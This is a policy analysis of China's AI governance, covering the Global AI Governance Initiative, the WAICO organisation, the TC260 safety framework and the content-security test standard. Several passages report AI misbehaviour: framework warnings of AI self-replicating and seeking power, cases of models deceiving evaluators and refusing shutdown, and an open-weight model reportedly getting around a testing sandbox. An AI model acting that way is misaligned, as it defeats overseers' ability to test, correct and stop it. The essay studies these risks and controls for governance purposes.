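In securitization theory, a security claim on this scale is a macrosecuritization. Its referent object is something larger than any state, such as humanity, civilization or nature. Vuori examined official Chinese language on the Cold War, nuclear weapons, climate change, terrorism and China's own global initiatives to find out when China makes such claims.

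China calls terrorism the common enemy of mankind, but it has preferred to treat climate change as a matter for ordinary politics. Vuori suggests that accepting climate change as a macrosecurity threat might have brought outside restrictions. China never adopted the argument that nuclear weapons threaten humanity's existence, and once condemned it as reactionary. Vuori found that even during the Covid-19 pandemic, the leadership said it was protecting the lives and health of Chinese people rather than those of humanity.

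Xi groups his global initiatives under the slogan of a "community of a shared future for humankind". According to Vuori, the slogan's overall effect is desecuritization, or taking a matter off the security agenda. China uses it to try to persuade other major powers that they need not treat China's rise as a threat.

The AI Initiative looks similar when read with these categories. China writes about humanity's wellbeing, interests and common values, mostly as things that AI should serve. It calls the risks "unpredictable" but does not claim that AI could destroy or permanently disable humanity. The Initiative contains nothing as definite as Vuori's example of what macrosecuritization might look like in cyberspace, which is a warning about a self-replicating, evolving AI virus that makes global communication impossible.

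Vuori notes that macrosecuritization can undermine a state's sovereignty. If a danger threatens everyone, governments may have to hand powers to an international body. China invokes humanity in the Initiative's opening paragraphs, but the proposals leave each state's authority intact, so humanity is a referent object only in a weak sense.

### The declarations of 2024 and 2025

China's next major text was the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), published that July. Its safety section starts with data security and privacy. The declaration kept the Initiative's provisions on testing by risk levels, traceability and joint action against terrorists, and added protection against hacking. It weakened other language, replacing "always remains under human control" with a reference to "human decision-making and supervision", and the criticism of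 exclusive groups and coercive measures with a wish to "avoid technical barriers". The milder language probably made the text easier for foreigners to support, but it also left a weaker basis for work on loss of control.

In the same year China put forward a resolution at the UN General Assembly on international cooperation in building AI capacity. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, so no member, including the United States, asked for a vote. This was a diplomatic success for China, though governments agree much more easily to spread AI capacity than to limit it. China followed up with its own capacity-building plan and a programme of international cooperation on applying AI. At home, TC260 described its AI safety framework of September 2024 as a way to implement the Initiative.

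On 26 July 2025, the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by describing AI as a possible "international public good" and calling both its opportunities and its risks "unprecedented". Xi had used the same word for both in his speech to the Politburo three months earlier.

The same day, the Chinese government proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, the foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and that any willing government could join. At the conference, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, supported a different idea, an international consortium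 to deal with emerging risks.

### WAICO's members and powers

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, but the United States did not join. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the signatories. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters, adds Belarus, Serbia and Cuba, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian founders.

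Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). It aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) gives the most specific account of its work. It was published by the RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, six of whose members signed the agreement, and it lists three main functions: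 harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together, and supporting open source.

Safety is therefore one of WAICO's aims, but neither account mentions a power to test models, inspect laboratories, collect incident reports or impose rules on members. Harmonized standards could eventually include a common way of testing for dangerous capabilities. Whether they will depends partly on who runs the organisation. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance in early August.

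WAICO also departs from what China first proposed. In 2023 China supported discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI, and the Shanghai Declaration still called the UN the "main channel". WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but Caixin Global reported that the organisation operates outside the UN system. This was quicker than waiting for all UN members to agree, and it gave China an organisation based in a Chinese city and made up of governments that had chosen to join.

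### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

The day after the signing, Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) devotes one of its four main points to risk. In it, Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". He had ordered the same system for China in April 2025 and was now recommending it to all countries.

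In the same paragraph he asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" when they deal with AI. He also opposed placing one country's security above that of others, which is the principle of common security stated in terms of what countries should not do.

Foreign media reported on this second half. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, read it as aimed at the growing securitization of AI. She reported that Donald Trump had shortly before used a prime-time broadcast to accuse China of the "largest compromise of election data in history". The European Union was another possible target. The Straits Times' *China's Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country* noted that the EU has also restricted Chinese technology imports on national security grounds.

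Xi put the two demands side by side without making either depend on the other, and in Chinese both come under *anquan*. He did not offer China's help with safety on the condition that others lift their restrictions. His wording leaves a negotiator free to discuss emergency response on its own, or to bring up chips whenever the subject is safety.

A measure that falls under both halves is harder to judge. Suppose a government stops a company from exporting a model because tests show that the model could help terrorists build a biological weapon. Xi asked countries to "prevent abuses and malicious use", so the ban looks like what he wanted, but it is also a technology barrier that a government justifies by national security. Xi gave no test for telling a legitimate restriction from an overstretched one, and neither did the Chinese government when it made the same complaint in its 2025 white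 paper.

Xi's concrete promises were about development. Over five years, China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars, and enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system. It would also develop AI application centres with six groupings of states, including the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the League of Arab States. Xi also called for early warning and emergency response for AI itself, but announced no funding, timetable or partner for this.

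### Room for cooperation or a bid for influence

The case for the Initiative is that a government that speaks for humanity can agree with other governments on dangers that threaten all humans without sharing their ideology, and that its own statements make such agreement harder to refuse. China has now included human control of AI in a document circulated at the UN and in a speech by its leader. Xu (2025), a commentator for China's state broadcaster CGTN, described the proposal for WAICO as a pivotal step in reimagining international arrangements.

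Critics see the initiative mainly as a bid for influence in the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Vuori argues more generally that a state making macrosecurity claims is seeking the position of a major power, and that the author of such claims is often hidden so that narrow interests look like moral ones. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China presents itself as the voice of developing countries that are "being left behind in the AI race". Caixin Global saw WAICO as a sign that China wants to lead on global AI standards and infrastructure.

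Much of the evidence supports the critics. China makes specific promises about training and technology but only general ones about safety, and countries that learn to use AI on Chinese systems may well keep buying them. According to the Chair's Statement in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, WAICO aims to bridge the AI divide by supporting the Global South. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's account, which presents WAICO as one of two diverging paths, the other being American export controls and exclusive groups.

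A bid for influence can still produce something useful. Developing countries signed up because they lack computing power, trained people and a voice in the rules, and China is offering some of each. A government that wants their support also has a reason to keep its promises to them. A clause on testing or human control can have value even if the motive behind it is self-interested. Washington argued at a UN dialogue on AI that July that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to Reuters, and it too had its own reasons for its position.

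This reply works better for the text of the Initiative than for WAICO. An agreement on frontier risk needs the countries whose companies build the most capable models, and the United States, which has the strongest models, is outside the organisation. WAICO can usefully help a ministry in Togo or Laos set up safety rules, but it cannot slow down or inspect an American laboratory, and nothing published about its functions suggests that it could do so to a Chinese one. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, devoted a podcast episode to WAICO and asked in it whether the United States and China could engage through the organisation.

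The modest technical clauses probably do more to make cooperation possible than the reference to humanity does. Testing by risk level, traceable systems, emergency response and action against terrorist misuse would be in both countries' interest even if each spoke only for itself. American negotiators could take up these points in the bilateral talks the two governments were preparing that summer, without joining WAICO or accepting China's position on supply chains. China might not let them limit the talks to these points, since it can always cite common security as a reason to discuss the restrictions too.

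## The TC260 AI Safety Governance Framework

China's Global AI Governance Initiative left testing, traceability and human control undefined. The standards committee TC260 has supplied the details since September 2024 in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and suggested countermeasures. TC260 revises the framework every September. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second version as a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. The risks listed include biological weapons, machines that seize power, unemployment and damage to "ideological security".

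### Authors and legal status

The CAC guides the drafting, and the drafters vary by version. TC260 released version 1.0. CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre for computer networks, developed version 2.0 with research institutes and companies, as Jiang reported in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (2025). According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0's acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei, as well as universities, research laboratories and technical bodies close to the government. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in a state academy for cyberspace studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

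The Framework has no legal force. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) describes version 1.0 as non-binding but helpful guidance. The CAC's notice on version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls that version a "technical document" of the committee. A company that ignores one of the Framework's recommendations breaks no law unless a binding rule contains the same requirement.

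Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster. Geopolitechs saw the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence while it was in no hurry to issue new binding law.

### The 26 risks of version 1.0

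The opening principles of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) repeat the two duties Chinese officials already have. TC260 asks its readers to "prioritize the innovative development of AI" and to treat the prevention of risk as the "starting point and ultimate goal". It promises timely measures against anything that threatens national security, the public interest or the rights of individuals.

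The framework follows its principles with a risk taxonomy, technical countermeasures, ten governance measures, and guidelines for developers, service providers and users. The taxonomy divides risks into "inherent" risks, which come from the technology itself, and "application" risks, which come from the way people use it. A closing table assigns technical countermeasures to each risk.

| Class | Group | Risks |
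|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Opaque reasoning, bias, fragility, theft and tampering, false output, adversarial attack |
| Inherent | Data | Illegal collection, harmful or poisoned content, poor labelling, leaks |
| Inherent | Systems | Defects and backdoors, attacks on computing infrastructure, disrupted supply chains |
| Application | Cyberspace | Harmful content, unlabelled AI output, leaks by careless staff, cyberattack, flaws that spread when developers reuse a model |
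| Application | Real world | Failures in sectors such as finance, energy and transport; ordinary crime; weapons |
| Application | Cognitive | "Information cocoons" that narrow what people see, cognitive warfare |
| Application | Ethical | Discrimination, disruption of the social order, loss of control |

The Framework included frontier risks from the beginning. In the entry on weapons, TC260 warned that AI could design cyber weapons and greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to make and use missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In the taxonomy's last entry, it warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

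TC260 classed a disrupted supply chain as an inherent risk, which is odd because the cause it describes is political. It says "certain countries" use technology barriers and export restrictions to hold others back. Like the Initiative's clause on supply chains, and unlike nearly all of the other 25 entries, this entry is a reaction to American policy. Elsewhere, TC260 tells companies that provide models abroad to comply with export control requirements, presumably China's own. It therefore accepts that a government may restrict AI exports, but objects to restrictions that hurt China.

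Several of the governance measures would matter for the most capable models if they were more specific. TC260 wants developers to register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold, but doesn't say what the threshold is. It proposes emergency plans, drills, and a mechanism for sharing information about risks and threats. It also suggests studying an "AI safety governance alliance" that would give developing countries more of a voice.

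### What changed in version 2.0

The preface to version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, states that AI had advanced "beyond expectation". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that this referred to two developments: reasoning models had become much more capable, and developers had released small but effective open models that almost anyone could run.

TC260 gave much more attention in version 2.0 to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In version 1.0, it had mentioned that reused models pass on their flaws, and otherwise recommended open source as a way to secure the supply chain. In version 2.0, it added that open foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The admission is notable because Chinese companies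 publish many such models and the government generally supports them.

The drafters added an explanation of how AI creates a weapons risk. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, looking up documents while answering a question. According to the passage Jiang quotes, extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to acquire know-how and build weapons, "undermining existing control regimes". The main remedy that Sheehan and Singer report is to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of the training set, which version 1.0 already included in nearly the same words.

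Version 2.0 also changed the remedies for loss of control more than the description of the risk. It says that a sudden leap in intelligence "cannot be excluded", and repeats the 2024 warning that AI could acquire resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power. But it makes preventing loss of control one of the Framework's governing principles, and adds an appendix on trustworthy AI whose first demand is that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" to stop a system at once.

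The other large addition was a third class of risks, for AI's effects on society. (Geopolitechs says version 1.0 also had three classes, but the text has two.) The new class includes emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots, threats to education and creativity, and the demand for electricity, land and water. The drafters also wrote that the value of labour weakens as capital, technology and data gain primacy, "leading to a marked decline in demand for traditional labor". In 2024 TC260 had said only that AI was changing traditional views on employment.

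SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* considers the grading of risks one of the two most important changes, along with the finer taxonomy. Version 1.0 contained only the idea of sorting AI systems into grades. In version 2.0, an assessor looks at three factors:

- the system's level of intelligence;
- the nature of its application;
- the scale on which people use it.

The result is one of five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. The drafters also reorganized the safety guidelines by stage of a system's life, from research to everyday use, instead of by type of actor.

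### Standards, and version 3.0

The Framework mostly lacks the testable requirements that a technical standard gives engineers. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the Framework, TC260 published a draft AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), which sets out the existing and future technical standards needed to carry the Framework out. According to Sheehan and Singer, some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were final and in effect by October. Labelling was an easy place to begin because a label is either present or absent. A standard for dangerous capabilities would first require agreement on how to measure them.

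Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading AI risk. It has since released another version of the Framework, but that version still presents the grading as a set of principles. The official notice of September 2026 does not mention a finished grading standard.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 in Jinan, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week. In its preface, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It warns that automated cyberattacks are upsetting the balance between attackers and defenders, and that dangers from cyberspace are spreading into the physical world. It also says that AI already shows signs of accelerating self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human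 foresight and control. In 2024, TC260 had placed the loss of control "in the future".

Much of the new material concerns agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares the new appendix on agents to personnel management. An organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and have a person approve high-risk actions. When it retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and shut down anything still running. These instructions are far more practical than "one-click control", and an auditor could check most of them.

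According to OhmyNews, the drafters also discuss real cases, including models that deceived their evaluators and refused commands to shut down. They provide for regulatory sandboxes, or supervised trials, with entry criteria for each sector and conditions for exempting participants from liability. China has already issued a standard on agent identity and has begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes Brian Tse, an AI safety researcher at Concordia AI, as saying the mandatory standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

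### An open-weight model with biological knowledge

Suppose a Chinese company trains a large model and publishes its weights. Weeks later, researchers find that the model gives people without laboratory training useful help in making a dangerous pathogen.

The model falls under the taxonomy's entry on weapons, which in version 1.0 covers helping non-experts design, synthesize, acquire or use a weapon. This is close to what AI safety researchers elsewhere call uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can do. Version 2.0 adds that the knowledge can come from training data or retrieval, and the entry on malicious models covers criminals who train the published weights further. On these points, the text is as specific as one could reasonably expect from a general framework.

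The countermeasures are a worse fit. In the closing table of its 2024 framework, TC260 assigned two to this risk: developers and providers should limit what the system does and remove features that people could abuse, and they should trace the end use of AI systems to keep them out of weapons production. Both work only while the chatbot runs on the company's own servers, where the company can block a question, look up who asked it and close the account. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model on private machines and train away its refusals, and the company has no record of what they do. A circuit breaker has the same weakness, since it would stop only the company's copy.

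The remaining measure is to exclude sensitive data from training. It still works after someone downloads the model, because a model cannot reproduce what it never learned. But in the 2024 table, TC260 listed it under poisoned training data and data leaks, not under weapons. The text also does not define which biological data count as sensitive. Much of what helps someone make a pathogen more dangerous also helps others make a vaccine, so a strict filter would make the model less useful for medicine and a loose one would achieve little. A model trained on filtered data can also still use retrieval to find the missing papers and explain them, a gap that follows from the drafters' own account of the danger.

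For open models, version 2.0 recommends only better assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. The recommendation also doesn't address the problem in this example, where the biological knowledge is a capability that works as well in a copy of the model as in the original, rather than a flaw that spreads by accident.

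Testing models before publication would help most. In version 1.0, TC260 tells developers to evaluate their models regularly, define the objectives of each test, and write detailed reports with plans for improvement. It does not describe a test for biological knowledge or name a result that should stop a release. TC260 also calls for commercial versions to be able to revert to earlier ones, but this would not affect copies already in circulation.

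An assessor would have trouble with all three factors in the last step, which is assigning the grade. A leading general model would score high on intelligence, but a small model specialised in biology might score lower and be more dangerous. The nature of the application is hard to establish because the company published the weights for any use. Scale is misleading because a single user could start an epidemic. As a result, one regulator could defend grading a model "considerable" and another could defend grading the same model "extremely serious".

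The framework leaves such questions to sector regulators and asks them to adapt the grading system to their own fields. The responsible regulator is fairly clear for a medical device or a driverless car, but a general model with dangerous biological knowledge could concern the authorities for health, agriculture, science or industry, or none of them. Sheehan and Singer call the grading system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and neither they nor SESEC mentions a grade at which a company is barred from publishing a model's weights.

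### Political content, cyberattack and loss of control in one list

Version 1.0 never mentions the Communist Party. Concern for the regime's security appears in phrases such as "ideological security", which TC260 lists alongside national security and citizens' lives and property as things that AI-generated content can threaten. The entry on harmful content has the same form as those on cyberattack and loss of control, and TC260 classifies all three as application risks.

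| Risk | Group | What is in danger | Technical countermeasure in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Cyberspace | Lives and property, national security, ideological security | Protect the model from interference and tampering |
| Cyberattack | Cyberspace | Network security generally | Protect the model from interference and tampering |
| Loss of control | Ethical | Human control over AI | Emergency controls in key sectors |

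The countermeasures do not match the risks very well. Protecting a model from tampering stops outsiders from making it produce forbidden content, but it does little for the victims of a hacker who uses an intact model to write malicious code. The separate entry on weapons, which includes cyber weapons, is paired with limits on features and tracing of end use. For loss of control, TC260 recommended "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" for AI used in government, critical infrastructure and services that affect public safety. Such controls would help in a power station but would not reach a system that had copied itself somewhere else.

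The thin entry on content matters less in practice because other rules fill in the detail. Sheehan and Singer observe that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI regulations, and they don't expect that to change. In 2024, no comparable rules supported the entry on loss of control. Companies can therefore have to do much more about one risk than another, even when the two look equal in the taxonomy.

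The framework has a separate entry for cognitive warfare, the use of AI to shape what a population believes. TC260 describes it as interference in the internal affairs and social systems of "other countries". This wording comes from the Initiative and also protects China's own political order.

According to an OhmyNews commentary, version 3.0 still covers ideological security, cognitive warfare and information cocoons, and still classes supply cut-offs caused by foreign export controls as an inherent risk. The appendix on principles of trustworthy AI, which began with human control in 2025, now includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The commentary contrasts this with the debate in the US Congress, which it says focuses on how powerful a model is.

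All these risks fit into one document because the word *anquan* covers them all, and because TC260 does not rank the entries. Chinese scientists who worry about extreme risks could therefore add paragraphs on self-replicating AI without arguing that it matters more than political content. The drawback is that a company can truthfully claim to have carried out an *anquan* assessment in line with the Framework when it has tested little besides its chatbot's political answers.

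The list is useful to foreign governments because they can accept some entries without accepting the others. An American official could accept the entry on weapons as written, and work with Chinese counterparts on tests for biological knowledge, without endorsing anything about ideology or supply chains. Such selective agreement would be harder with the appendix on trustworthy AI. A joint statement adopting its principles would include the right not to take sides, which Beijing could then cite against any American attempt to recruit allies for export controls.

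### Written for standard-setters or for diplomats

The framework's passages on extreme risk are more likely to reflect what officials believe, and to appear later in standards, if TC260 writes for Chinese ministries and companies. If it writes mainly for foreign readers, it may have included them to appeal to that audience.

TC260 probably wrote the Framework with foreign readers in mind. It ties the Framework to the Initiative and published an official English text with each version. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, wrote in a commentary on version 2.0 that its measures on labelling and deepfake detection show China's "openness and willingness to cooperate". In its release notice, the CAC quoted a CNCERT/CC official who expected the document to advance cooperation under multilateral mechanisms.

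Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework's audience is primarily domestic. They point out that the CAC released version 2.0 at its own cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China presented a vaguer initiative on spreading AI through the economy. They also cite the standards that followed version 1.0. In their view, the Framework lets China lead by example abroad but does not prepare any specific international agreement.

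Events in 2026 mostly support them. TC260 again chose the cybersecurity week for the release, and much of the new material is instructions for engineers and compliance officers. But the Foreign Ministry used the document within a day. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that on 15 September, shortly before Xi's expected visit to Washington, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited version 3.0 when journalists asked about warnings from American AI researchers. He presented it as evidence that China takes the risks seriously.

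The drafters write for standard-setters, and diplomats then quote the Framework. This is probably better for cooperation than a text written only for diplomats, because when a Chinese negotiator refers to the Framework, the other side can ask which standard implements the passage and which companies follow it.

### How much weight the extreme risks carry

Two of the Chinese experts who explained version 2.0 to the public emphasized the extreme risks it covers. Hong considered their inclusion one of its most important updates. He wrote that the Framework had brought existential risks, such as AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI, "into policy considerations". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, saw a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing assorted risks to keeping the technology under human control. He said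 the Framework guards national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

Hong and Wang claim that AI could end humanity's survival, which is much stronger than the Initiative's language, where China mostly invoked humanity as something AI should benefit. The CAC published Wang's commentary on its website, so the regulator was at least comfortable with it. Still, both men were explaining an official document to the public and had every reason to make it sound important. Both extreme risks had also already been in the taxonomy since 2024.

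Sheehan and Singer are more cautious. They note that outsiders don't know how the Party ranks the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. They find that China still gives more weight to development than to risk, "in both rhetoric and practice", and that its system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the American one. But they think work on the technical details may be giving substance to safety language that had been mostly symbolic.

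Their caution seems right for 2025, but the evidence has since moved somewhat towards Hong and Wang's view. Loss of control went from the last line of the taxonomy in 2024 to a governing principle in 2025, and in 2026 the drafters added a detailed appendix on agents. Officials have begun to speak in the same terms. The Standard reports that on 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. The same article describes how Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox of the UK's AI Security Institute in August, so Chinese regulators can no longer treat the problem as a foreign one.

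Governance of the two extreme risks has not advanced equally, however. An organisation that controls its own agents can follow the new instructions on identity, permissions and human approval. Such controls would not keep biological knowledge out of a model that anyone can download. Stricter limits on such models would be harder on China's industry, because so many Chinese companies compete by publishing their weights.

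Outside researchers have already used the Framework as common ground. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) cites it because the Framework recognises both routes to catastrophe, weapons in the wrong hands and loss of control, and calls for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks. The paper's threshold for catastrophe includes damage of at least billions of dollars, which it notes is consistent with both the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Senate Bill 53. Tse likewise told The Standard that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in how they frame and prioritise them. The two governments could therefore probably agree fairly quickly on a description of the worst cases. Agreeing on what a developer must do about them would be harder, since TC260 has not yet settled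 that for China's own open-weight models.

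## Which AI risks Chinese law and companies act on

TC260's Framework, which is voluntary, lists a chatbot's political errors alongside a model's help with a pathogen, but Chinese law treats the two very differently. Before a company offers a chatbot to the public, it must show regulators that the chatbot rarely produces forbidden content. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) observed in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that catastrophic risk had entered Chinese policy only through non-binding documents.

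### The binding rules

China's binding AI rules are fairly recent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the years from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy. Since then, the CAC has written and enforced rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels for AI-generated content. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the CAC uses the term "content security" for the political concern behind most of these rules.

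The most important rules for large models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The CAC issued them in July 2023 with six other bodies, including the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, and they took effect that August. The health authorities, who would matter most for a biological risk, did not sign them.

Under Article 17, a provider must register its model and pass a security assessment before launch if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of Article 4, the provider must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is reasonably transparent and reliable. The assessment therefore protects consumers as well as the Party. But the duty depends on a model's influence over the public rather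 than its capabilities, so a powerful biology model that a few laboratories use may not need an assessment, even though a weak model inside a popular news app clearly does.

The duties also apply only to services offered to the public. They do not cover a company that trains a very capable model and runs it only in-house, even though a loss of control could easily begin there.

Later binding rules extended the list of harms beyond politics. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. The labels protect readers from deception and help the authorities trace rumours. Rules to protect users of human-like services, such as companion chatbots, followed in July 2026. They are part of a wider change that Sheehan describes, in which the CAC and the bodies under it have begun, over roughly the past two years, to target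 psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of AI agents.

The legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in an October 2025 amendment, which took effect in January 2026. The new article covers AI risk monitoring, risk assessment and security oversight, and endorses the use of AI for cybersecurity. The article is broad enough to include every frontier risk, but it is directed at the state and sets no test for companies, so developers' duties stay the same until an agency writes a rule under it.

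### What the content test measures

In February 2024, TC260 explained how to carry out the assessment in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually cited as TC260-003. SESEC describes it as a clear standard for the assessment under Article 17. Its successor is a national standard with nearly the same title, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The national standard is formally only a recommendation, but it is meant to support registration and testing, so a company that wants to register a model has little reason to ignore it.

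Under the national standard, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might provoke a bad answer, and updates it every month. The questions must cover 31 risks in five groups.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating socialist core values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
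| Violating the rights of others | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccuracy or unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The eight risks under socialist core values make up 26 percent of the list. The three that concern the state itself (subverting state power, harming the national image and promoting separatism) are political in a narrow sense and make up about 10 percent of the list. The group also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which most governments would want a chatbot to avoid.

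A company can give politics more attention than the minimum numbers require. It may use the other 870 questions for any risk, so the core-values group can take up from a fifth to almost two thirds of the smallest permitted bank. The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, with at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other three groups have no keyword minimum.

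The assessor draws at least 1,000 test questions at random. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, both when people check them and when software does. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer must include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

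None of the standard's 31 risks concerns weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An assessor could perhaps classify bomb-making instructions as other illegal content or as harm to another person's health, but the standard does not require a question about them.

Adding help with biological weapons to TC260's list of 31 risks would make little difference, because the pass rate is an average over all the answers. Suppose TC260 gave the new risk 50 of the 2,000 questions. A random draw of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 in full would lose 2.5 percentage points, and would still pass at 97.5 percent if the rest of its answers were safe. An average is a sensible measure for insults and slanted history, where the harm grows with the number of bad answers, but even one useful answer about a pathogen may be too many.

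In the 2024 document, TC260 did tell providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test to this advice, and the national standard omits it. The drafters may have thought it fit better in the Framework, which came out between the two texts. Even so, a company preparing to register a model in 2026 has less reason to consider biological weapons than one that did so in 2024.

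The national standard also lacks the 2024 requirement to assess whether a company's supply of chips and software is secure and stable. That requirement was the only part of the test that foreign export controls could explain. The rest would have a purpose even if the United States had no AI industry, so the content test is a clear case of parallel securitization.

It is uncertain how strictly officials apply all this. In a note to its translation of the national standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition and the pace of new models. Those doubts probably apply least to political content. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a companion draft on training data, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes both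 people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Party rule.

### Who would respond to an AI emergency

In February 2025 the Central Committee and the State Council issued a new national emergency plan, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed. AI safety appears in it once, in a list of things that local governments and ministries should monitor for early signs of trouble. Zhang and colleagues point out that the list also contains earthquakes and infectious diseases, and conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The entry is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the list also includes crop pests, food safety and unusual movements in the financial markets.

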